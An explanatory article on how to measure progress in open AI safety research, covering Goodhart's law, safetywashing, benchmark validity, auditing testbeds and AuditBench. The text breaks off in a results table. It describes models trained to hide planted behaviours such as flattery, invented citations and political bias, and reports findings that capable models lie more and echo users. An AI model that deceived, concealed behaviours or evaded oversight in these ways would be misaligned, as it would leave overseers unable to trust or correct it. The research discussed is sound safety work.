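# Choosing progress metrics for open AI safety research projects

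## Open AI safety projects and the measures used to judge them

An open AI safety project is a research effort on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that publishes its code, data, tests or findings for outsiders to use or add to. Companies, governments, universities, nonprofits and small groups of volunteers run these projects. They test how AI systems behave, look for hidden faults, and check whether a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Most projects give their products away and so have no sales figures. Maintainers and funders instead look at papers, pilot deployments (limited trials on a real system, with an organisation that has a use for the result), stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the number of contributors.

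The products differ a good deal, and so do the traces they leave in public. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, is an evaluation framework, meaning software that other people use to write and run tests of language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, on which researchers can compare methods of finding those behaviours. Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, is an auditing tool in which one AI model probes another and a third scores the transcripts. Other programmers tend to write add-ons for a framework. A benchmark can support a whole line of research without anyone changing its code, and a company can run an auditing tool in-house for a year without anything appearing on GitHub.

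### AI assurance

Much of this work contributes to AI assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance in general as "measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or process"; AI assurance applies this to the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against the benchmarks in a technical standard. Communicating covers reports, dashboards and, in the longer run, certificates. The techniques range from risk assessment, which suits questions with a lot of uncertainty, to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement.

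An open project seldom covers all of that. A benchmark provides measurements, but someone outside the project must still decide what score is good enough for a hospital or a bank. In its example of a bias audit, the British guidance treats how to measure bias and how much bias is acceptable at release as separate questions.

The existence of a tool also does not show that it helps. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could cause harm.

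### GitHub vocabulary

Several common measures are counts that GitHub displays, and GitHub defines the terms in its glossary. A repository is in effect a project's folder, with all its files and the history of every change to them. A commit is one recorded change. An outsider who wants to change the project usually makes a fork, a personal copy that leaves the original untouched, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the original. The maintainers accept ("merge") or reject the proposal.

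A GitHub star is "a bookmark or display of appreciation for a repository". A user can give one with a single click, without having run the software. A dependent is a package or repository that needs another one to run. GitHub lists the dependents of public repositories. Dependents are closer to evidence of use than stars are, because a programmer had to build something on the code.

GitHub's glossary defines a "contributor" as someone who does not have collaborator access (standing permission to work in the repository) but whose pull request the maintainers have merged. That definition may exclude a project's own staff, while other tools count everyone who has written a commit. Two people can therefore accurately report very different contributor counts for the same project in the same week. A "milestone" on GitHub is a way to track a group of tasks or pull requests, but for a funder it is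 a result due by a date.

### From inputs to impact

People who evaluate public programmes arrange such quantities along a chain. Inputs are the resources that go in, chiefly money and staff. Activities are the work that turns inputs into outputs, a definition that the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Outputs are what the project produces. Outcomes are the changes that result when others use the outputs, and impact is the longer-run effect on the world. The vocabulary developed in foreign aid, but the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* recommends it for any field of public policy and for academia.

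In a hypothetical project to build an auditing tool, the input is a grant that pays two engineers to write and test the software. The outputs are the released tool and the paper published with it. A company then runs the tool before launching a model and finds a fault. The outcome is that the company repairs the fault, and the impact is that fewer people are harmed.

| Stage | In an open AI safety project | Measures found here |
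|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, paid staff, volunteers' time, computing power | Grant size, headcount, contributor count (in part) |
| Activities | Writing code, running experiments, reviewing changes | Commits, pull requests, contributor count (in part) |
| Outputs | Papers, tools, data, tests | Number of papers, number of software releases |
| Between output and outcome | Outsiders notice the work and try it | Stars, forks, pilot deployments |
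| Outcomes | Outsiders rely on the work and act differently | Dependents, continued use after a pilot, faults repaired |
| Impact | AI systems do less harm | No routine count |

Contributor counts measure an early stage of a project, the work people put in. They give some indication of the project's health but little of how useful it has been to anyone. Stars are harder to assign to a stage, because attention comes after an output exists and often leads to nothing more. A pilot is a later stage than a star because an organisation has spent time on the tool, though it may drop the tool a month later.

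The stages also differ in how far the team controls them. The OECD's *Working Definitions* (2002), discussing governments, describes outcomes as "not usually completely controllable" by whoever produces the outputs. Similarly, a team that publishes a paper cannot make a company act on it. Early-stage measures are therefore a fair test of whether a team did its work, but weak evidence that the work was useful. Late-stage measures can record a useful result that the team did little to cause. The company in the example might have found the fault anyway, in which case the open tool deserves little of the credit. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, accordingly directs evaluators to establish what effects a programme has, "for whom and why", which requires more than a count.

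### Metrics, milestones, proxies and validity

A metric is a quantity that someone records repeatedly to judge how a project is doing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a measure as any rule that assigns a number to a state of the world, and says a measure becomes a metric when people base decisions on it. A milestone is a stated result that a project either reaches or misses by a given date, such as "three outside organisations run the tool every month by 30 June".

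Nobody can measure usefulness directly, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing they care about. Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects what people say it measures, so it depends on the claim. The star count is a nearly perfect record of how many accounts clicked a button, but a much weaker measure of use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual usage or importance.

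Administrative counts can also mislead. The catalogue entry for the evaluation framework mentioned above, Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*, shows 1,281 stars, 286 forks and 0 releases. The catalogue counts only releases on GitHub, but the UK AI Security Institute distributes the software through PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the team has never shipped anything.

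### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A proxy can stop working once people pay attention to it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

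The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. He argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it. He added that the indicator will also increasingly distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Both effects appeared in an experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, where teaching contractors were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the children had learned, and the teaching got worse too. The contractors argued that everyone had agreed on a higher score on that one test as the goal. Grant recipients could make the same argument if their milestones specify only a score.

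Assurance has a version of this problem too. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, runs a programme called *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. One of its questions for 2026 is which incentives would produce good assurance "rather than performative compliance", meaning checks that firms carry out for show.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are usually all called Goodhart's law. They write G for the true goal and M for the proxy, and consider a decision-maker who cannot see G and so accepts anything that scores above some threshold on M.

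**Regressional** failure requires only noise. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus some error. Choosing the projects with the highest M favors both high G and lucky errors, so the chosen projects will on average be worse than they look. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of G for a given score m is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, a project that scores two units above average on the proxy is probably about one unit above average in usefulness. When a funder ranks repositories by stars, some will be near the top because a famous programmer happened to mention them.

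Only a perfect proxy would remove this effect. Whether the effect is fairly harmless depends on how the errors are distributed. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the option with the highest score remains the best bet, and a reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, denies that the effect is Goodhart's law at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, and M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Choosing the highest score is then a bad policy. Whether popularity counts behave like this is an empirical question, though one viral post can add more stars than a year of good engineering.

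**Extremal** failure happens when the relationship between a measure and a goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. Height helps in basketball, yet the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A project that grows from one contributor to six has probably become sturdier, but it would be rash to assume the trend continues to six hundred, when reviewing small changes might take up the maintainers' week.

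**Causal** failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against an automatic scorer, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but a system that learns only to write longer answers does not improve their quality. A maintainer who splits one paper into three makes the same mistake. The error arises only when someone intervenes, so a funder who only uses paper counts to choose among existing projects faces problems from noise and extreme values but has not yet changed how the counts relate to the goal.

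**Adversarial** failure occurs when people with their own aims learn which metric the decision-maker uses and raise it without serving the goal. An aspiring basketball player might lie about height, and some repository owners buy fake stars. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the decision-maker creates the incentive, and recall the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret, which may work inside a company but is hardly possible for a public funder that has to publish its criteria.

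### Who uses the measures, and for what

Maintainers use the numbers to decide where to put their time. They can tell that a conference talk reached people if stars jump afterwards, and a fall in outside pull requests may mean that the instructions for newcomers are out of date. The proxies are mostly good enough for such modest inferences.

Funders decide which projects to support and whether to renew that support. The British government, for example, has set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance methods, and its 2025 roadmap raises the possibility of funding pilots too. Funding on that scale gives applicants a reason to produce whatever the funder measures. He and colleagues also describe startups that bought stars because venture capitalists consult star counts when judging whether a product is viable.

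Adopters, the organisations that might build on a tool, want to know whether it works on their systems and whether anyone will still be maintaining it in two years. Forecasters, who estimate the probability of future events, first need a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

Star counts are close to ideal for forecasters because they are public, exact and easy to check on a given date. A question such as "Will this repository have 2,000 stars on 30 June?" leaves almost no room for dispute. Star counts are less useful to someone choosing a safety tool, since a tool that many people have noticed may still have gone months without repairs. Contributor counts are more useful to adopters, who have good reason to care whether five people or one could fix the code, but forecasters must first settle which of several definitions of "contributor"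 applies. A funder cannot learn from either count whether AI systems have become safer, even if the forecasts are well calibrated.

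## What counts as useful progress

A result from an open AI safety project counts as useful progress when it meets four conditions:

- It bears on a real safety question or decision.
- It adds something that general gains in AI capability would not have brought.
- It would not have appeared as soon without the project.
- People outside the project can use it or check it.

Many cases are easy to judge without a definition. If a company runs a new auditing tool and finds a serious fault that its existing tools missed, the tool's makers have clearly achieved something. The conditions matter more for a negative result, a popular tool that measures the wrong thing, a maintenance release, or a theorem that nobody has applied yet.

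### A real question or decision

Applying the first condition means naming someone with a decision to make and saying which result would change it. That person might be a regulator, an engineer choosing a monitor for a deployed model, or a researcher deciding what to work on next year.

Negative results often count as useful progress. In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, published a negative result about sparse autoencoders, a tool in which it had invested heavily. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that these features would match concepts a person could recognise. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to check the features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the autoencoders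 on a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to drop its refusals, and kept some of these back for testing.

The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. Probes were almost perfectly accurate, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

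The team then deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It also expected linear probes to be a practical way to monitor frontier models with little compute. A funder who had paid to show that autoencoders worked best would have recorded the project as a failure.

A failed experiment deserves this credit only if it was careful enough to give other researchers a reason to change course, which a null result caused by a bug would not do. Smith and colleagues used a strong rival method for comparison and retrained the autoencoders in several ways to check whether poor training explained the result. They also disclosed that they had used autoencoders to clean the data, which slightly favoured the probes.

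Sound negative results are more valuable because they are scarce. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), who ran their own comparison, noted that few published results showed autoencoders failing to help with practical tasks. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies had relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, which measures how closely an autoencoder can rebuild the activity it has taken apart. That proxy can be badly misleading, because a team could improve it for a year without learning whether its tool worked. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

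### More than capability gains would have brought

Developers release more capable models every few months, and many safety scores rise along with capability. The second condition therefore requires differential safety progress, which is improvement in a system's safety beyond what general gains in capability would have brought. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of passing off capability improvements as safety advances, turned this idea into a three-step empirical test of benchmarks.

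1. Put the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, in effect a weighted average that gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate the models best. This single component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models.
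3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation with the capabilities scores. Spearman's measure compares only the order of the models. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Identical orders give 100% and reversed orders −100%.

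For comparison, Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 67.5% among the capability benchmarks themselves, and they treat anything below 40% as low. The correlation with capabilities was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers. More capable models tend to do better on both because people prefer competent answers, although developers had presented both as measures of alignment with human preferences.

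The 67.5% is a rough yardstick because it appears to describe correlations between pairs of single benchmarks, while the safety benchmarks are correlated with a composite. A component that explains 70.8% of the variance has a typical correlation of about 84% with the benchmarks it combines (the square root of 0.708, for ordinary rather than rank correlation). Measured against 84%, Chatbot Arena is further from a pure capability test than the 67.5% suggests, though still far above the 40% line.

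Other safety areas gave very different figures:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems more able than their supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Older attacks on text models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
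| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Calibration on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. WMDP correlated negatively, but it tests hazardous knowledge with the scoring reversed, so models that know more in general are almost bound to do worse. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative. More capable chat models tended to repeat the user's preferred answer more often, so waiting for better models would not have solved the problem.

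How closely a calibration metric tracks accuracy can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. In this decomposition, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one that is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence has a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Both have zero calibration error, so the whole difference comes from accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, against 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

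A correlation of this kind describes a benchmark across many models. A project that offers a safety technique needs a different comparison: one model's safety and general scores before and after the team applies the technique. Ren and colleagues doubt that such reporting norms hold once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a bias test that includes unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlate 76.8% with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind citing them as safety results. They also list grant applications among the sources of safetywashing, since researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. A funder can at least require the before-and-after comparison in the terms of the grant.

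### Objections to the correlation test

A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that assigned random scores would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a less obvious example. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. One possible metric is specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe. Across 20 models, specificity had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, which makes it look largely independent of capability. But a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score.

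A property can also matter even if it improves with capability. A hospital choosing a model today cares much more about whether its answers are true than about why. Ren and colleagues argue more narrowly that if scaling will probably fix a problem, researchers should spend their time on problems that will persist. That inference depends on how well the benchmark measures the property. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for other researchers (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), concedes that a benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it fails to capture the property, including the ways the property might later diverge from capability.

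*The Sweet Lesson* argues that good solutions to safety problems should get better with more computing power. Ren and colleagues want this too, and propose judging techniques partly by how much they make safety improve with scale. If every developer adopted such a technique, a valid benchmark would start to show a high correlation because the safety research had succeeded. A high correlation is therefore a reason to choose a different problem for the next project, but it is a poor basis for judging completed work.

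The third objection concerns the choice of models. The 2024 panel included Llama-2, Mixtral and Qwen-1.5, which are now several generations old. A reader of the summary pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The reader also noted that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the figures depend on the models and capability tests, and recommended calculating them within one class of models at a time.

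Later evidence supports the caution. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between specificity and MMLU on their first nine models, but 0.16 on 20. They also measured how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This reliability had a correlation with capability of −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, although the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no real change. Anyone who cites a capabilities correlation should name the models and recalculate it when a new generation arrives. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that draws on the safetywashing study, proposes a reporting standard for such details, covering model versions and the methods testers use to draw out performance.

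### A popular tool that measures the wrong thing

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. Researchers often use it in experiments on truthfulness and deception. However, a model can score well just by knowing more, even if it isn't more honest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test first gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, then asks it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and a belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A developer who used TruthfulQA to track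 honesty could have seen the score rise from one model to the next while lying became more common.

TruthfulQA may be useful for measuring whether models repeat misconceptions. But it fails the first condition as a measure of honesty, and its popularity makes the problem worse because more people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Sometimes only the scoring rule is at fault. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The same model would get only 0.5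 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. Rescoring the existing records this way takes almost no work.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found several common problems. 81% test only for risks that the designers already knew about, and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

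Much of their criticism concerns chains of proxies. A designer starts with an idea such as "toxicity", chooses prompts to represent it, and reduces the replies to a number. Halving that number may not halve the harm to users. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%). But after allowing for how often each occurs in real conversations, the estimated exposure is about 1 case per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

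*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that scores depend on the test procedure. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well but largely failed on harms that depend on values or context. A project with a narrow, concrete test may therefore have a stronger claim to progress than one with a general safety score.

### Sooner than it would have appeared anyway

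Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774. Cotton-Barratt's *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses the case to show why influence alone is a poor measure of a discoverer's contribution. The discovery transformed chemistry, but without Scheele it would have come only about two years later. Cotton-Barratt applies the same reasoning to research funding, valuing an investment by comparing what would happen with it and without it.

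Funders can roughly estimate a project's contribution by multiplying its monthly benefit by the number of months sooner that benefit arrived. Suppose a new test prevents ten serious failures a month, and another group would have released an equivalent four months later. The first group deserves credit for about 40 prevented failures, even if people use its version for years. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the four months will always be a guess. Funders can improve the guess by asking what other teams have announced and how long similar work took them.

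Taken too literally, this condition would penalise replication. Several groups published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders at around the same time, so each one made the problem known only slightly sooner. Yet Smith and colleagues said that no single negative result would have changed their views much, and they changed course partly because the other groups' findings agreed with their own. A replication should get credit for increasing confidence in a result, even if it doesn't lead to an earlier discovery.

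Maintenance is harder to judge. A release of an evaluation framework might add no features but adapt the software to a changed model interface and correct how it reads answers. This meets the first condition if people base decisions on the tests. The corrections can matter a good deal, and could change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues had to exclude one model from their R-Judge results because they could not interpret 21% of its answers. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models.

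A maintenance release can do damage if it makes a benchmark's new scores incomparable with old ones without notice. Yu and colleagues advise benchmark teams to record the exact model version, the date of access, the prompts, and the version of any model used as a judge, because small changes may alter a safety verdict. They also want teams to keep revising benchmarks as evidence comes in. A good maintenance release corrects the benchmark and keeps the earlier version available for comparison.

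The time gained from a maintainer's repair should be counted from when users would otherwise have had a shared version that everyone can install and cite. AI coding tools have made routine fixes easy, so an outsider might well have written the same code within days. But if every user patches a private copy, their results drift apart. Without the repair, a shared fix may have taken a week for a framework with a dozen active maintainers, and could never have arrived for a benchmark whose only author has moved on.

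### Use and checking by others

Openness lets outsiders use a result and find its flaws. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness in R-Judge's headline score by running the benchmark's official code and scorer. A company's private test could have had the same flaw for years without outsiders noticing. This condition requires enough data, code or argument for outsiders to check the result, which a polished announcement may lack.

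A theorem that nobody applies yet meets one of the two criteria for useful progress, because others can check the proof. It is less clear whether the theorem meets the other, which is that it bears on a real question. *The Sweet Lesson* relays a useful division of labour from a talk by a researcher named Irving. Theorists work out what a procedure would do under ideal conditions, such as unlimited computing power, and experimenters check whether those conditions roughly hold. One such procedure is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a judge reach the truth. A theorem might show that honesty wins under ideal conditions, and experimenters would then have to find out whether real training comes close to them.

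On this view, an unapplied theorem can count as progress if it concerns a procedure that someone uses or plans to use and states assumptions that others could test. An impossibility proof may count immediately, since it can stop people from pursuing a method that cannot work. A theorem about an idealised agent, with no stated way to apply it to a real system, is more speculative. It may turn out to be very useful, but a funder should not count that usefulness before it appears.

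The third condition also applies to theorems, particularly as AI systems do more of the mathematical work. Africa argues that AI can help brainstorm formalisations (precise mathematical versions of a loose concern), but that people still have to judge whether a formalisation captures the right concern. If so, a project's most distinctive contribution may be the choice of what to prove, since an AI system might soon have produced the proof anyway.

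### Progress relative to capabilities

Safety research can steadily produce useful results and still fall behind the systems it is trying to make safe. Absolute progress is measured against the field's own past, for example by checking whether auditors catch more faults than they did last year. Relative progress is measured against the growth in what AI systems can do. Because AI now does part of AI research, the two could diverge quickly.

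Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following this. They warn that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Three of the metrics allow a fairly direct comparison:

- **Performance on research tasks.** Testers would compare AI systems' gains on safety research tasks with their gains on capabilities tasks. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, which leaves an obvious opening for open projects to write tests of, say, interpretability research.
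- **Controlled experiments.** Researchers would compare people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. These experiments are expensive, and differences in the participants' skill make it hard to compare one year with the next.
- **Staff surveys.** Companies would ask whether AI saves as much time on the safety team as on the teams that train models. Surveys are cheap, but people can misjudge how much faster they work.

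The proposal treats oversight separately and defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose 200 pieces of AI-written work need careful review each week and people review 100 of them. A year later, people review 200 a week, but 1,000 need it. Reviewers have doubled their output, while the gap has grown from 100 to 800.

No single figure measures all of this. Planted sabotage attempts can show how often a company's checks work in a controlled setting. That measures its capacity for oversight, but staff may still skip the checks under pressure. Time records and later searches for defects give a better idea of how much oversight actually happens. Counts of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research indicate how much oversight is necessary, though they miss any attempt that stays hidden. A rise in recorded defects could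 come from worse work or from more thorough checking.

Companies hold most of the data, and much of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, or build survey and time-tracking tools for companies to adopt.

Funders can use relative measures to decide which areas need more work, but should be cautious about judging a single project by them. A small team that publishes a sound test has not failed just because a large company doubled its computing budget the same month, and it deserves no extra credit if capabilities stall. A project's effect on the gap can also be hard to predict. A tool that halves the time needed to review AI-written code will narrow the gap if staff use the hours they save to review more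 of it. Chan and colleagues note that staff could instead spend those hours advancing capabilities, which would increase the amount of oversight needed.

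## Shared tests as a measure of progress

To compare two auditing tools, researchers need to run both on the same test. A testbed provides a fixed set of models or tasks with known answers for this purpose. If enough projects used the same testbed, their scores could show whether a whole line of research was advancing.

### The case for an agreed number

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed such a score for alignment auditing, the practice of investigating AI systems for concerning behaviours or goals. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in three steps:

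1. Fields that agree on a number organise themselves around it. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. People who make AI systems run efficiently track speed. The numbers are imperfect, but researchers in each field agree that improving them is probably progress.
2. Alignment research has no such number. Newcomers are therefore unsure what to work on, a few senior figures effectively set the direction, and nobody can tell which approaches are paying off. A team gets little feedback on a project until it sees how people receive the paper.
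3. The success rate of an auditing agent could fill the gap. An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model on its own. Researchers give the agent one extra tool at a time and record how often it finds a flaw that they already know about. The change in its success rate is the tool's contribution.

The third step depends on agents, because people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the Anthropic work behind the proposal, adds that auditors vary in skill and that there are too few experts to produce statistically meaningful results. An agent can repeat the audit from scratch as many times as the budget allows.

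The comparison with architecture design is the weakest part of the argument. Perplexity is measured on real text, which is close to what a model handles in use. Researchers plant the flaws used in an auditing test, so the score is a proxy for success at finding flaws that nobody planted.

Marks acknowledged this and claimed only that the score had "the right shape to be a progress metric". In August 2025 there was one high-quality testbed for open-ended audits, a model with a hidden objective, and it had no open-source replication. The Anthropic team had therefore tuned its agents on the same model it used to test them. This is especially risky in auditing, where most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, because a researcher who already knows the flaw can easily nudge the agent towards it by accident.

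Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. Because they know what they planted, they can count what an auditor misses as well as check what it reports. But Marks warned that if all the evidence came from such models, the field might develop methods that work only on them.

### Can anyone score a major advance beforehand?

Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. Ngo argued that great science introduces new concepts, which nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it should solve. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would settle was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo added that if physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to improve, they would have lost most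 of the later progress, because they could not have known which numbers mattered. Ngo also thought bad metrics were worse than none, and wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising someone else's proxy.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and denied wanting people to introduce metrics in general. Marks replied that a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody else can. Physicists did so in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors had thought possible. Marks also pointed out that Ngo's argument is an objection to setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it comes with a number. Marks thought the useful question was whether auditing in particular is a bad problem to set.

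Both positions are reasonable, but for different uses of the score. Using it to compare auditing tools requires only that finding hidden flaws stays worthwhile, which seems safe to assume for some years. But Ngo's objection would apply if a funder used the score to choose between an auditing tool and a new theory of how models form goals. The theory would score nothing until someone turned it into a tool, however important it was.

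Other replies accepted the general idea but doubted the details. Fabien Roger thought the hard and valuable part was building the flawed models well. Roger expected most methods to succeed on a given model nearly always or almost never, so a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a tool that obviously helps. Ryan Greenblatt worried that today's models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes simple questioning look more effective than it would be against the systems Greenblatt fears most. Marks confirmed that building the models took a lot of work. The existing one had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though another might take only 1.5 to 3.

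### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, released AuditBench, which put the idea into practice. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models was trained on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to stop. The milder version of this training used only conversations with the confessions edited out, while the stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The team made one model for each combination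 of the fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training, for a total of 56.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per target model, there were 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in total.

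| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
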